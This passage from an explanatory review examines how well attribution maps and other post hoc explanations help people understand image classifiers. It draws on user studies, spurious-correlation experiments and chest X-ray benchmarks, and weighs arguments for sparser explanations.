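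Faithfulness did not explain the difference, since methods with better deletion results were, if anything, slightly less useful. Visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. In the paper, this similarity correlated strongly with low utility, and every method had a high similarity score on the foxes. But maps failed on only one of the three tasks, so anything else that distinguished the fox task from the other two could produce much the same correlation.

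If the paper's explanation is right, adding the missing weak features would not have helped with the foxes. The wolf task didn't test coverage either, because readers only had to recognize one large cue, the background.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 participants wavy curves, so that recognizing objects could not help them. A hidden peak or valley determined each curve's class. One group saw a heatmap that highlighted exactly the stretch that mattered. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Participants then predicted the class of new curves, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

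| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When the overlap was 70% or less, no participant got more than 75% right. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people with poor maps couldn't reliably tell that they had misunderstood. Shifting a highlight leaves part of the evidence unmarked and marks an equal stretch of irrelevant curve, and the study can't separate the effects of these two errors. Each curve also had only one informative feature, so the study didn't test maps that omit a second one.

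### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

People often use attribution maps to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the planted feature if adding it to clean images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class it was planted in.

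One study measured how closely maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the model that relied on the tag scored 0.71, and a normal model that ignored the tag scored 0.76. The maps could therefore lead a reader to suspect the normal model as easily as the one that relied on the tag. When a model relied on blur instead of a tag, all the methods did poorly at revealing it.

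Even a perfect map can't highlight a tag on a clean image, because the tag isn't there. The gradient maps of tag-reliant and normal models were only weakly similar on clean X-rays (0.37 for bone age), so the maps did differ. But a developer with a single model has no normal one to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation. Even if an explanation contains enough information to reveal a shortcut, a person still has to notice that information.

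Adebayo and colleagues therefore also ran a user study. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on one.

| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
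|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only people who used TCAV after a warning clearly rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more cautious, lowering the rating from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 wouldn't keep the classifier out of use.

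### Chest X-rays

A radiologist who trusts a map may not look closely at a region it leaves dark. Researchers can compare maps with experts' outlines using CheXlocalize, a public benchmark of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines of each finding, and three others outlined the findings independently, so researchers can also measure how closely experts agree.

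Of seven attribution methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference. Its overlap with the reference was still 24% lower on average than the second group of radiologists achieved, and 76% lower for lung lesions. Grad-CAM did worse on small or irregular findings, perhaps partly because each cell of a 14 × 14 map is more than 140 pixels wide when the map is stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide. On two findings, however, its overlap was higher than the radiologists'.

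Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark in a larger study. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital, and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 Stanford findings, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. DenseNet's results varied greatly by finding. Its maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the first hospital but only 5.3% of thickened lung linings in Hanoi.

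When a map disagrees with a radiologist, the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may use something the radiologist would not. For example, a classifier might detect collapsed lungs partly from the tubes that doctors use to treat them. A faithful map should then highlight the tube, and anyone who rejected the map for missing the lung would miss a useful warning about the model. Covering the lung and the tube, separately and together, and checking how the prediction changes would help distinguish the two explanations.

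The absence of a feature can also be evidence in medicine. Radiologists recognize a collapsed lung partly by the lack of normal lung texture near the edge of the chest.

Chapagai and colleagues' maps did depend on their models. Replacing DenseNet's final layer with random weights reduced the correlation with the original maps to 0.03. But this did not make them useful for catching errors. For each finding that a network flagged, the researchers calculated

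$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image inside the chest}}.$$

A value of 1 means the map highlights the chest no more than chance would. For DenseNet, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct flag scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, first by $E$ and then by the network's confidence; guessing would give 50%.

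| Site | By location of attribution | By confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

Adding $E$ to a confidence-based detector calibrated at the original hospital did not help meaningfully anywhere, and it made the detector worse for DenseNet in Hanoi. The results rule out a gain of more than 1.1 percentage points at any site. This makes sense because a confident false alarm is often based on something that resembles disease, usually in the chest.

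However, $E$ is a crude measure, because it is still high when a map highlights the wrong lung, an error a radiologist would notice. Chapagai and colleagues' results show that a highlight in the chest does not indicate a correct answer. They don't show how often maps mislead doctors, because the study did not include readers.

The classifier's cut-off can hide more than the map does. With thresholds from the original hospital, DenseNet flagged only 0.8% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, although it still ranked patients with edema above those without it 83% of the time. If a system draws maps only for flagged findings, the reader sees no edema map for the other 99.2%.

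Poor maps may also lead doctors to distrust the model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained of broad highlights, misaligned colour scales and incomplete coverage. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their complaints were about how well the maps matched their own judgement, so some of that distrust may have been undeserved.

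### Mistakes that follow from a missing feature

Readers can easily take a dark region to mean that the model ignores it. The clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticized made the same faulty inference from Shapley values near zero, although nobody has shown that its conclusion was false. Clark and colleagues say that developers and users widely make the reverse assumption, that a highlighted feature must be informative about the class.

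In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but when asked about something it didn't show, they often made a plausible assumption without realizing it. For example, some judged a feature's importance from the shape of a curve that showed only how the output changed with that feature. Further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake.

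In a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot explained what the explanation could not support and why, then offered one that could answer the question. Participants became significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions. The explanations in this study lacked certain kinds of information rather than low-scoring features, so the result is only indirect evidence about omitted features. Still, it suggests that a caption saying that uncoloured regions may also affect the output would help more than a second map.

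Such a caption could also state which comparison the map is based on. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" need different maps. A reader who takes a map for the second question as an answer to the first could conclude that the model ignores everything the two breeds share. They propose separate maps for broader questions such as "Why dog?", which would show those shared features.

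If a map shows only one of two shortcuts, a developer can miss the other. Suppose a model relies on a hospital tag but could also use a stripe at the edge of the X-ray. The developer sees the tag on the map, crops it out of the training images and retrains, and the new model switches to the stripe. Each step has some support. Khakzar and colleagues found that some attribution methods tend to mark only one of two interchangeable patches, and Shah and colleagues found that networks learned neglected features once the dominant one was gone. The danger is plausible but undocumented, since neither study followed a developer through the whole sequence.

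The evidence for false reassurance is mixed. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants failed to reject faulty classifiers, but those who saw SmoothGrad maps trusted the classifiers less than those who saw no explanations. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from the harm done by a systematically biased model. Neither study shows that omitted features caused these failures.

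A direct test would vary only what the map leaves out. Researchers could adapt Baer and colleagues' curves by giving each one two informative features, then highlighting both for one group of participants and only the stronger one for another. They would then compare how well each group predicts the model's output when the stronger feature is absent.

### The case for showing less

Defenders of sparse maps can reply that a complete explanation is of little use if nobody can read it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* gives the extreme example of listing all of a model's parameters, which would be perfectly faithful but impossible to understand. On the husky-and-wolf task, the simplest maps, meaning those whose image files compressed best, were also the most useful. This pattern was unclear on the leaf task, and complexity did not explain the failure on the fox task.

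Other studies partly support the reply. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. It also reports a comparison in which the amount of information did not significantly affect performance. *CoAX* (2026) simulated human readers and found that showing more attributes of each example lowered their understanding when they had no explanation. Attribution scores offset this loss, which suggests that a longer list may be manageable if the scores help people navigate it.

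How much to show depends on what the reader needs to decide. Someone checking whether a model relies on one large, obvious cue may do best with a simple map. An auditor who needs to know whether a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode should change the postcode and see whether the output changes, rather than rely on a top-five chart. For readers in between, grouped scores and a bar for the remaining features keep the chart short without suggesting that the features not shown individually contributed nothing.
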